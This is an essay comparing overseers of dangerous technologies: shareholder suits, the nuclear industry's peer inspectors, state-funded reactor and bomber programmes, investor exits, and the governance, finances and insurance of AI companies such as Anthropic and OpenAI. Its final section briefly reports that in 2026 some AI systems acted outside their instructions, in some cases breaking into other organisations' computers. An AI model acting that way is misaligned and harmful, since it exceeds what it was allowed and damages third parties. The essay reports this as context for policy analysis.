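The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid all of it, according to OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021), and the money, less lawyers' fees, went to Boeing. Bloomberg's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021) puts the cost of the crashes to the company at more than $20 billion, so the settlement equaled a little over 1% of it. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation or safety experience and an ombudsman to hear engineers' concerns. These terms, agreed after both crashes, might reduce the risk of another.

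The victims' families got none of this money because the claim belonged to the company. Directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, so a shareholder who sues them for neglect sues on the company's behalf, in what lawyers call a derivative suit. The court counts the company's losses, such as fines, cancelled orders and compensation payments. A fund with 1% of Boeing's shares therefore gained at most about $2.4 million, through the value of its shares. Boeing had also been paying for the directors' insurance, so its shareholders had partly funded their own recovery.

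The families had to claim from Boeing separately, and many sued. To resolve a federal fraud charge, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to set aside $500 million for the families and pay $1.77 billion to the airlines that had bought the plane.

A derivative suit can cover harm to outsiders only if the law makes the company pay for that harm. The Price-Anderson Act caps what an American reactor owner pays for an accident, so the owner's shareholders could not sue careless directors over damage above the cap. Japan does not cap a reactor operator's liability. After Fukushima, shareholders of the plant's owner, TEPCO, sued its former executives, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then about $95 billion. No individual could have paid that much. An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2025 because it did not think the executives could have foreseen the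 tsunami.

The duty is also weakest where a technology has few rules. Delaware judges have mostly applied *Caremark* to companies that broke the law. In 2022 one judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached, partly because the company had not broken any law. This matters for new technologies, including AI, although some AI companies have trusts or charters that give their boards wider duties. In 2025 Delaware also narrowed the records that shareholders can demand, so future plaintiffs might receive far fewer pages than those in the Boeing case did.

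### Reactor owners as one another's inspectors

The owners of American reactors did more than any shareholder suit required. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation got out, but the owner had only $300 million of insurance for a clean-up that cost about $1 billion.

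Before the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every reactor owner joined. Joseph Rees (1994) explains their reasoning in *Hostages of Each Other*. Another bad accident anywhere might have turned the public and Congress against every reactor in the country, so each company's investment depended on the worst-run plant.

INPO sends teams, including staff on loan from other companies, to inspect and rate each plant. Chief executives learned one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, where a poor rating was embarrassing. The industry's insurers also based their premiums partly on the ratings, which gave them the information about each firm's precautions that Shavell's theory calls for.

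INPO needed a regulator's help with the most stubborn companies. Its inspectors criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a severe report on its senior managers, and the company's chairman and president both left in early 1988. Peer pressure therefore worked best when backed by a regulator that could close a plant, much as Hausman argued about merchant owners.

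Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to one or two in the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, and no reactors stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison.

INPO and the NRC also missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency accepted a delay until February 2002. Its inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision.

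The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold them from the public. People who live near a reactor therefore cannot see how INPO rated it.

### Comparing the overseers

| Overseer | Information | Motive | Speed | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
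| Congress, 1943–45 | A few leaders knew | To win the war and avoid waste | No safety review | Complete, but unused |
| Joint Committee, 1946–77 | Nearly everything | To expand atomic energy | Before some decisions | Very strong |
| House appropriators, 2004 | A public budget request | Doubts about the need for the weapon | Within a year | Complete, over the next year's money |
| Boeing's shareholders | Internal records, after the crashes | Their own losses | Three years after the first crash | None directly |
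| INPO and the insurers | Regular inspections, kept confidential | To protect every owner's investment | Before an accident | Little without the NRC |

The joint committee is the clearest evidence that information and power do not make an overseer careful. It had more of both than any other body in the table, but it mostly wanted the work to go faster. Boeing's shareholders had a strong reason to want to prevent crashes, but they learned what the board had neglected only after 346 people had died.

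INPO's members had a motive the others lacked, since each expected to lose heavily from another's accident. Gan's model includes a similar shared loss, but its AI labs still race because they are also competing for a prize. American utilities in 1979 mostly sold power in separate territories at regulated prices, so one company gained little by getting ahead of another. They could share safety methods without losing customers, which helps explain why their self-regulation worked as well as it did.

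## Programme histories of state persistence and investor exit

House appropriators stopped the nuclear earth penetrator while it was still a study. Stopping is harder once a project has buildings and a payroll, and in theory it is hardest under a soft budget constraint, where the project can expect its funder to cover its losses. But a funder that is slow to drop failing work may be quick to drop successful work that is dangerous. Dropping either kind of work can leave waste for someone else to clean up.

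### The nuclear-powered bomber

In May 1946 the US Army Air Force hired a company to study whether a nuclear reactor could power a bomber, which could then stay in the air for days without refuelling. The main obstacle was weight. The crew needed a shield against radiation, and the only way to keep it light was to make the reactor small, so the reactor had to run several times hotter than a submarine's. In 1948 a panel of experts at MIT found a strong probability that some form of nuclear flight was possible, according to a review of the programme by GAO, Congress's audit office. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 5*, a hostile history, reports that the panel also warned that the plane would take at least fifteen years and a billion dollars, by which time missiles might have replaced it. The programme ended in March 1961 after fifteen years and $1,040 million, and no plane had flown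 on nuclear power.

In April 1953 the National Security Council, which advises the President, resolved to eliminate the nuclear-powered aircraft programme, and the Defense Department struck it from the next budget. But the Air Force kept the contractors working with money left over from previous years. By November 1954 it was telling General Electric, the largest contractor, that it urgently needed a nuclear-powered bomber that could also fly faster than sound. Officials cancelled that bomber in December 1956 after meeting President Eisenhower. Four months later the Air Force told Congress to expect a first nuclear-powered flight in late 1963 or 1964.

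GAO counted eight successive goals for the nuclear aircraft programme in nine years. According to Arnold Air Force Base's *History in Two*, the Air Force introduced one of them, a missile-carrying plane that would patrol continuously, to keep the programme alive. Several advisory panels urged the Air Force to develop a better reactor before planning any flights. In July 1959 the Pentagon's research chief, Herbert York, complained that after 13 years and most of $900 million the programme was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly". That month builders finished an $8 million hangar and test building at the government's reactor station in Idaho, seven months after the Atomic Energy Commission had decided that no nuclear plane could fly from there.

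The plane had determined supporters in Congress. Melvin Price, an Illinois Democrat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made sure that appropriators gave it more than Eisenhower requested. Power Magazine also reports that the Air Force placed contracts in politically important districts. The aircraft work at the Idaho station was to employ a thousand labourers, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024).

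Having two funders also helped the programme persist. The Air Force paid about $518 million and the Commission about $508 million. When the Air Force stopped funding engine research in Connecticut in 1957, the Commission took over part of the work, and in December 1959 the Air Force took it back. Neither agency had a loan to recover, and each could point to the other's support. Dewatripont and Maskin expected several financiers to be stricter than one, but the lenders in their model all wanted a profit.

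The Joint Committee blamed the delay on indecision, with some justification. In 1959 it described the spending of $150 million a year as a holding operation that let officials avoid a choice. GAO also recommended steadier goals, though it did not examine whether the changes in goals had been justified. President Kennedy ended the programme two months after taking office, when long-range missiles could already do much of the bomber's job.

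Concern about crashes probably protected the public more than the budget process did. In December 1957 a hazards panel advised that early nuclear-powered flights take place over the ocean. A converted bomber had already carried a small reactor over land on test flights to study the shielding, but the reactor did not power the plane.

### Breeder reactors in Tennessee and Japan

A breeder reactor makes more plutonium fuel than it burns. In the 1960s American planners expected uranium to become scarce and expensive by the 1980s, which would have made breeders worth their high cost. The government chose a site on the Clinch River in Tennessee for a demonstration plant. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which opposes the spread of plutonium, there were two other motives: the Atomic Energy Commission was running out of projects to match its large budget, and President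 Nixon wanted government-funded jobs that would win votes.

The estimated cost of the Clinch River breeder reactor rose from $699 million to $3.6 billion, according to GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982), and the higher figure excluded the cost of its plutonium. Electricity companies had promised a fixed sum of roughly $250 million, so taxpayers bore almost all of the increase.

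President Carter tried to end the Clinch River breeder reactor project in 1977. He argued that breeders could spread the means to make nuclear weapons, that the country no longer needed them soon, and that the plant's design was obsolete, small and expensive. Congress kept funding it, and GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) called the result a stalemate. There was a serious case for continuing, as GAO thought that a strong breeder programme would be hard to keep without the plant and that building one demonstration reactor would not commit the country to using breeders widely.

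By the end of 1980 the government had spent about $1 billion, and GAO reported that finishing would take another $2.2 billion. Stopping would cost between $248 million and $422 million, according to GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981). If $V$ is the value of the finished reactor, $F$ the cost of finishing and $T$ the cost of stopping, the government should have continued only if

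$$V > F - T$$

which here means a value of at least $1.8 billion to $1.95 billion. The $1 billion already spent does not enter the calculation. Dewatripont and Maskin's model can't explain why Congress continued, because its poor projects get cheaper to finish as money is spent. Clinch River had more left to pay than its whole original estimate, even after allowing for prices having roughly doubled.

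Local interests better explain the Senate's support for the Clinch River reactor. The majority leader, Howard Baker, represented Tennessee, where it was to be built. In December 1982 the House removed the project's money and the Senate restored it by 49 votes to 48, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982), an environmental group's scorecard. By then conservatives had joined the opposition. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) argued that the reactor would probably never pay its way and might discredit the technology it was meant to promote.

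In 1983 the Energy Department proposed raising part of the money for the Clinch River breeder reactor from private investors. GAO's *Comments on a Plan for Obtaining Private Financing for the Clinch River* (1983) warned that the plan could cut spending in the short term but raise the government's total cost. The Senate rejected the plan in October 1983, and the project ended after the government had spent roughly $1.7 billion.

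In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied the Clinch River breeder reactor and five other federal attempts to develop commercial technology, including a supersonic airliner and synthetic fuels. They judged only the communications satellite programme a clear success, and the government cancelled it anyway. They argue that support in Congress depends heavily on who holds the contracts, so a programme is most secure when it is building something large, regardless of its test results. Six big programmes are a small sample, and a study of cheap research grants might have found more success in state funding.

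Japan kept its own breeder much longer. Monju, a state-funded reactor on the Sea of Japan coast, first produced electricity in August 1995. That December, liquid sodium coolant leaked and caught fire. The operator then released edited video that hid the worst of the damage. Monju restarted in May 2010, but three months later a machine weighing about three tonnes fell into the reactor vessel. In 2012, inspectors learned that staff had skipped checks on nearly 10,000 components.

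The Japanese government gave up on the Monju breeder reactor in December 2016. Monju had cost more than 1 trillion yen (about $9 billion) and had run for some 250 days in 22 years. Restarting it would have cost at least another 540 billion yen. The host region opposed closure, and breeders would have helped Japan keep its promise to use its almost 48 tonnes of plutonium for peaceful purposes. Dismantling the reactor should take until 2047 and cost about 375 billion yen.

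### Reactors that utilities and lenders abandoned

In 1979 American companies and public utilities were operating 70 commercial reactors and had 102 more under construction or planned, according to GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project*. The number in operation peaked at 112 in 1990, so the owners had dropped roughly half of the 102. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast, high interest rates made long construction expensive, and safety rules became stricter after Three Mile Island.

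Some investors left very late. The owners of the Zimmer plant near Cincinnati began building in 1972. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission halted safety-related construction in 1982 because of poor workmanship, and in January 1984 the owners abandoned the almost complete reactor. They converted the plant to burn coal. State regulators often let utilities charge customers for part of an abandoned plant, which reduced shareholders' losses and may have encouraged them to wait. This protection was partial, and Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 over its Seabrook reactors.

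The largest failure combined public management with private money. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency formed by local public utilities, began five reactors in the 1970s and sold bonds to pay for them. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal seller of electricity, backed the bonds for the first three. For the last two, 88 utilities promised to pay whether or not the reactors ever worked. The estimated cost of all five rose from about $4 billion to nearly $24 billion by May 1981. The agency could no longer raise money for the last two and cancelled them in January 1982.

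In June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's utilities had never had the legal power to promise bondholders repayment even if the reactors failed. The Washington Public Power Supply System then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, at the time the largest default by an American public body. Bondholders had kept lending for years as cost estimates rose, because the promise seemed to protect them. They settled their lawsuits in 1988 for about $753 million, a third of what they had lent. The agency finished only one of its five reactors, and the Bonneville Power Administration's customers had to repay the debt on two others that never ran.

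### Gene therapy and Theranos

Investors may also leave a technology that later proves valuable. Many investors lost interest in gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. In 2002 French doctors reported leukaemia in a child they had treated for a severe immune disorder, and more cases followed. Biotechnology shares in general had collapsed in 2000, so the deaths and illnesses were only part of the reason money became scarce.

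Public agencies and charities continued to pay for much of the research. A French muscular dystrophy charity supported laboratories near Paris, and an Italian one supported treatments for rare immune diseases. James Wilson, who had led the Gelsinger trial, returned to laboratory research with money from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and found safer viruses for carrying genes. Investors returned in large numbers around 2013. American regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and one for a fatal muscle disease, which used a virus from Wilson's laboratory, in 2019. Dewatripont and Maskin's objection to strict lenders applies here, because the field looked much like a failure halfway through.

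Investors can also back a technology that does not work reliably, as they did with Theranos. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. It raised more than $700 million, and in 2014 investors valued it at $9 billion. The company ran most of its tests on other firms' machines. Most of the large investors had not asked for audited accounts. Holmes held nearly all the votes, so shareholders who had doubts could not have removed her.

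The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the problems at Theranos in October 2015. Three months later, federal inspectors found that the company's California laboratory put patients in immediate danger. Yet in December 2017 the investment firm Fortress agreed to lend Theranos up to $100 million, secured on its patents. The company closed in September 2018. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, and a judge ordered $452 million in restitution, almost all of it to investors. Arizona, where most of the patients lived, had already obtained $4.65 million in refunds for them.

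| Project | Main source of money | Warning | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomber | State | Security Council decision, April 1953 | March 1961 | 8 years |
| Clinch River | State | Carter's proposal to stop, April 1977 | October 1983 | 6½ years |
| Monju | State | Sodium fire, December 1995 | December 2016 | 21 years |
| Washington reactors 4 and 5 | Lenders | $24 billion estimate, May 1981 | January 1982 | 8 months |
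| Theranos | Investors | Newspaper report, October 2015 | September 2018 | 3 years |

Investors and lenders stopped failing work sooner than Congress did in these cases, but the length of each delay depends on which warning it is counted from. Costs at the Washington reactors had been rising since the mid-1970s, and counting from then would add about five years to the delay there. These projects are famous failures, so they cannot show how often either kind of funder stops in time. The most plausible reason for the difference is that lenders could end a project by not lending more, whereas opponents in Congress had to outvote the project's supporters.

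### Giving up a weapon that worked

By 1969 the American biological weapons programme was 26 years old and had cost roughly $700 million, less than the nuclear bomber. Trials in the Pacific had shown that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect animals over a wide area. The Nixon administration began a review in May 1969, and on 25 November President Nixon renounced the weapons and ordered the stocks destroyed. The army finished destroying them by 1973.

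Nixon had unusually little to lose by giving up germ weapons. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that germ weapons were unpredictable in battle and cheap enough for poorer countries to copy. He also turned part of the main laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, over to cancer research, which protected some of its jobs. In 1975 a Senate inquiry found that a Central Intelligence Agency scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison in defiance of Nixon's order. The Soviet government also had nuclear weapons when it faced the same choice, but it built Biopreparat.

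Investors rarely face this choice so directly, because a dangerous product that works usually makes money. The closest parallel in the PFAS cases is 3M. In May 2000, under pressure from the Environmental Protection Agency over a chemical that was building up in people's blood, 3M announced that it would stop making a group of products worth about 2% of its sales. It also stopped supplying C8 to DuPont, which built its own plant and began making the chemical in 2002. 3M's exit from a profitable market led a customer to take over production, whereas Nixon's order bound every American laboratory that the government paid.

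### The waste at West Valley

Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to recover its uranium and plutonium, and leaves an intensely radioactive liquid. In 1966 a private company, Nuclear Fuel Services, opened the first commercial reprocessing plant in the United States at West Valley, south of Buffalo, on land owned by New York State. The Atomic Energy Commission had encouraged companies to enter the business and supplied about 60% of the fuel the plant processed.

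The company shut the plant in 1972 to enlarge it. By 1976 it expected new safety rules, especially on earthquakes, to raise the cost to about $600 million, and it left the business. Its lease allowed it to hand the site back to the state, with some 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid in underground tanks and more waste in burial grounds. Getty Oil, which owned the company by then, could have paid far more than it did, but the lease did not require it to, so the company escaped the cost of the waste without needing limited liability or bankruptcy.

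Congress agreed in 1980 that the federal government would pay 90% of the cost of treating the liquid and cleaning up the plant, and New York the rest. Between 1996 and 2002 workers sealed the liquid in 275 canisters of glass, which are still on the site. The Department of Energy had spent about $3.1 billion by 2020, and demolition of the main building began only in 2022. The total cost of the clean-up is still unknown because the two governments have yet to decide what to do with the buried waste.

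Nuclear Fuel Services operated its private plant for six years and paid into a fund for the site's long-term care, which held about $4 million when the company left. Invested at 5% a year from 1976 to 2020, that would have grown to about $34 million, or 1% of what the department spent.

Since 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required reactor owners to show that they will have the money to dismantle their plants, usually by building up a fund while the reactor is earning revenue. The federal government took responsibility for the plants' used fuel and promised to start collecting it in 1998. It has still not opened a permanent storage site, and taxpayers have paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages for the delay.

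## What AI companies' filings show about investor control

Investors in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, have about as little power over its leaders as Theranos's investors had over Elizabeth Holmes. Anthropic warned them of this before selling them shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, contains the terms. Buyers can sue over false statements in an S-1, so it is better evidence than a press release, though lawyers also write it to protect the company from such suits.

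Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 per share, above its announced range, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). On 20 November, it announced that it and its selling shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's proceeds after fees at about $117 billion.

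### Who elects whom

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None on general matters |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
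| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A few limited matters |

The general vote decides ordinary shareholder matters and fills three of the seven board seats. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct its share of the vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders' Class A shares give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Through the LLC and these shares, the founders together control about 61% of the general vote. Their shares and options were worth roughly $139 billion at the offer price, or about 9% of the company.

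The trust fills the other four seats. Anthropic designed it as a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan for the trust to elect a growing number of directors over time. The trust has had the right to elect a majority since February 2026.

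The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can elect directors who might. Other people can also overrule the trust, though who they are seems to have changed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, complained that stockholders could apparently override or abolish it and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's reading of the October filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If this is right, the trust can still be overruled, but the IPO moved that power from outside investors, who want a return, to people who run the company.

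The founders' special vote has no expiry date. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report on a September draft, lists the reasons a founder loses membership of Founder LLC: quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. When two or fewer founders or successors remain, a transition begins that ends the special share's power. Because successors count, the arrangement could outlast most of the founders. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds, asks companies to end unequal voting within seven years of listing.

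Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue for damages, but has no standing to argue that the directors should have put the public first.

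### Warnings written for shareholders

The registration statement has about 93 pages of risk factors. The regulator requires a company to describe what could make its shares a bad investment, so a catastrophe belongs there mainly as a threat to the company's value. This limits what the pages can reveal about danger to anyone else. A company has little reason to leave out a risk it takes seriously, since a warning protects it in court, but it also has a reason to describe that risk mildly to potential investors.

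Mowshowitz, who worries that advanced AI could kill everyone, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated controlling AI systems as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic does warn that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". As an example, it says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

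Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic's refusal to adopt pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development, on its own. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the other pacing measures to apply to the whole industry. Its business plan depends on what he calls "closing the loop", using AI systems to build better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Gan's race model partly supports the company's position, since one lab's restraint brought only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors were more hopeful that one firm's caution would slow the others, but Anthropic has not tested that.

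### Bills that come due whether or not revenue does

Anthropic rents most of its computing power and orders it well in advance. Its commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also sells a competing model. Together these come to about 14 times Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its commitments total about $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September. Roughly half of the total is due by 2030 and the rest by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion of future leases alone in the October filing.

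Revenue is much less certain. Customers mostly pay for what they use, and five of them accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If Anthropic withdrew its models for three months to fix a safety problem, it would lose about $16.8 billion in revenue at the third quarter's rate and still owe suppliers about $17.7 billion.

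That does not mean the company is close to failing. Some reports blamed the cost of data centres for its loss of about $80 billion in the first half, but nearly all of the loss came from accounting rules that made its convertible notes look more expensive as its valuation rose. The operating loss was $693 million. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the IPO, so it now has perhaps $248 billion. Suppose revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030. With its cash, Anthropic would have

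$$248 + 4.25 \times 67.2 \approx 534$$

billion dollars to meet some $450 billion of commitments. About $84 billion would be left to pay for staff, taxes and any further computing over more than four years, or $20 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore survive a pause of several months, but not a long period without growth while it also competed for more computing power. The commitments make a slowdown expensive, while the money from the IPO makes a short one affordable.

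Anthropic's suppliers also own part of the company. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, and both sell Anthropic computing power. Google bought $10 billion of shares in the private sale, which reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from it by the same amount. AMD, a chip maker, promised to invest as Anthropic installed its chips, and paid $2.5 billion towards that. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic the money to rent it, and bought about $1 billion of stock.

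Class N shares give these companies no general vote, but their contracts set when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that nobody has shown that a supplier used these rights to pressure Anthropic. Even so, when Anthropic trains a larger model, a supplier that owns shares gains from both the sale and any rise in the stock. Perkin-Elmer was in a similar position in the genome race, when it sold machines to both sides.

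### OpenAI's investors had no votes either

Events at OpenAI have shown how much investors can do without votes. A non-profit board controlled the company, and investors in its commercial arm could earn only a limited return. On 17 November 2023 four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

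Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not a dispute about safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether investors override safety decisions, but strong evidence that a board's legal power has little effect if the staff and the main supplier of computing can both leave. Anthropic's trust has the same weakness, since four directors could dismiss Amodei but would still need the engineers to stay.

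Investors then used contracts to change OpenAI's structure. Those who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not reorganise within two years. In 2025 the Japanese firm SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion unless OpenAI reorganised by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation that October, removing the limit on investors' returns and turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in which Microsoft held about 27%.

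But the investors did not get full control. OpenAI's non-profit, which kept about 26%, still appoints the directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, set conditions before letting the plan go ahead, including a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. Anthropic has no comparable agreement with public officials. Such an agreement, though, will last only as long as the officials are willing to defend it. A scholar interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change any terms that made a public offering difficult.

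In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected OpenAI to publish its registration statement before Anthropic set a price. OpenAI instead postponed its offering, and Altman cited safety concerns. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* does not expect OpenAI to list before 2027. Outsiders therefore know about OpenAI's investors mostly from announcements and press reports, which lack the legal penalties that make a registration statement more reliable.

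### A shield for safety or a missing check

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), some observers think the founders' control can protect long-term research from demands for quick returns. Others worry that a small group will set the rules for a widely used technology for years.

Theory gives some support to the first view, because limited liability gives shareholders a reason to press for more risk than the public would accept. An ordinary listed company that held back a profitable model might face a campaign to replace its directors, but Anthropic's shareholders cannot win such a campaign. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the October filing that the extra votes were meant to insulate the leaders from outside pressure. Investors accepted these terms, and orders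 came to nearly seven times the shares on offer, although Axios had suggested that the company's public purpose might lead some of them to value the stock less. Nobody can know what the price would have been with ordinary votes.

The second view rests on the fact that shareholders sometimes ask for more safety. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with those of Meta, Musk's companies and the New York Times. At the New York Times, a family's special shares elect most of the board to protect the paper's independence. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes helped the company resist activist shareholders, who spent years raising concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle those concerns. In research by Naaraayanan and colleagues,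 activist investors also got companies to cut toxic releases. Founders with voting control could have blocked those campaigns too.

Anthropic's founders have mixed incentives. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which would leave them about $4 billion each at the offer price. That fortune would still grow with the company, and the pledge does not reduce the wish to win. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

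Anthropic differs from Meta mainly in its trust, which could in principle install directors who disagree with the founders. Mowshowitz expects the trust to behave like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The public record so far shows no disagreement between the trust and the founders, so nobody has seen whether the trust would act on one. The arrangement removes one source of pressure to hurry, but suppliers' bills and competition from rival labs remain. In Gan's model, that competition was a much larger force than investors' impatience.

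### Could insurers do the job?

An insurer might discipline Anthropic if shareholders cannot and the state does not license its models. It would inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out when this should reduce harm. As in Shavell's model, insured companies take less care unless the insurer monitors them. Trout sees the most room for improvement where other pressures are weakest, in catastrophic accidents that hurt people who are not customers. Buyers may stop using a chatbot that gives bad advice, but few can judge the chance that a model helps someone attack a power grid.

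Anthropic could need insurance even though, at $1.5 trillion, it is worth far more than the firms in Shavell's account of injurers who cannot pay. Most of that value would vanish in a catastrophe, and suppliers would compete with victims for the rest. Suppose the company had $250 billion left, had caused $1 trillion of damage and owed suppliers $500 billion for broken contracts. If all the claims ranked equally, victims would recover about 17 cents on the dollar.

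Trout expects little from voluntary insurance. He proposes that the government require insurance only for catastrophes, preferably from one specialised insurer that the leading developers own jointly. He would ban captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they provide no outside supervision. Trout cites critics of regulation by insurance who have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging them to comply superficially or hide information. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but it did not fund the research.

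Price alone would be a weak discipline for a company of this size. Assume that a policy covers $20 billion, more than all the money available after an accident at an American reactor, and that rushing a model raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. A fair premium would rise by

$$0.015 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$300\text{ million}$$

which is less than two days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If rushing added even 1% to the company's value, its owners would gain $15 billion. The insurer would have to cover something closer to the full damage before the premium made anyone hesitate, and no insurer has that much capital. In 2025 press reports put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, and several large insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

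An insurer could have more influence by refusing cover. If the law barred a developer from releasing a model without insurance, the insurer's inspectors could stop the release however small the policy was. The reactor owners' institute worked in much the same way, with ratings that affected premiums, but it still needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut Peach Bottom. An insurer owned by AI developers would have a harder task, because the developers compete for the same customers and each could gain from a rival's delay.

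## How markets and governments reacted when AI companies slowed down

During 2026 several AI companies paused or delayed work after their systems had acted outside their instructions, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. Investors and governments then had to decide how much they valued a slowdown. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but they can sell their shares, as can the owners of the chip makers and data centres that depend on AI companies' spending.

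Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued both for and against the view that commercial pressure harms safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he warned that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks worse. If he is right, investors favour whoever is ahead, and a company that slows down alone should lose value. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz goes further and argues that Anthropic's own effort to lead also pushes its rivals to race.

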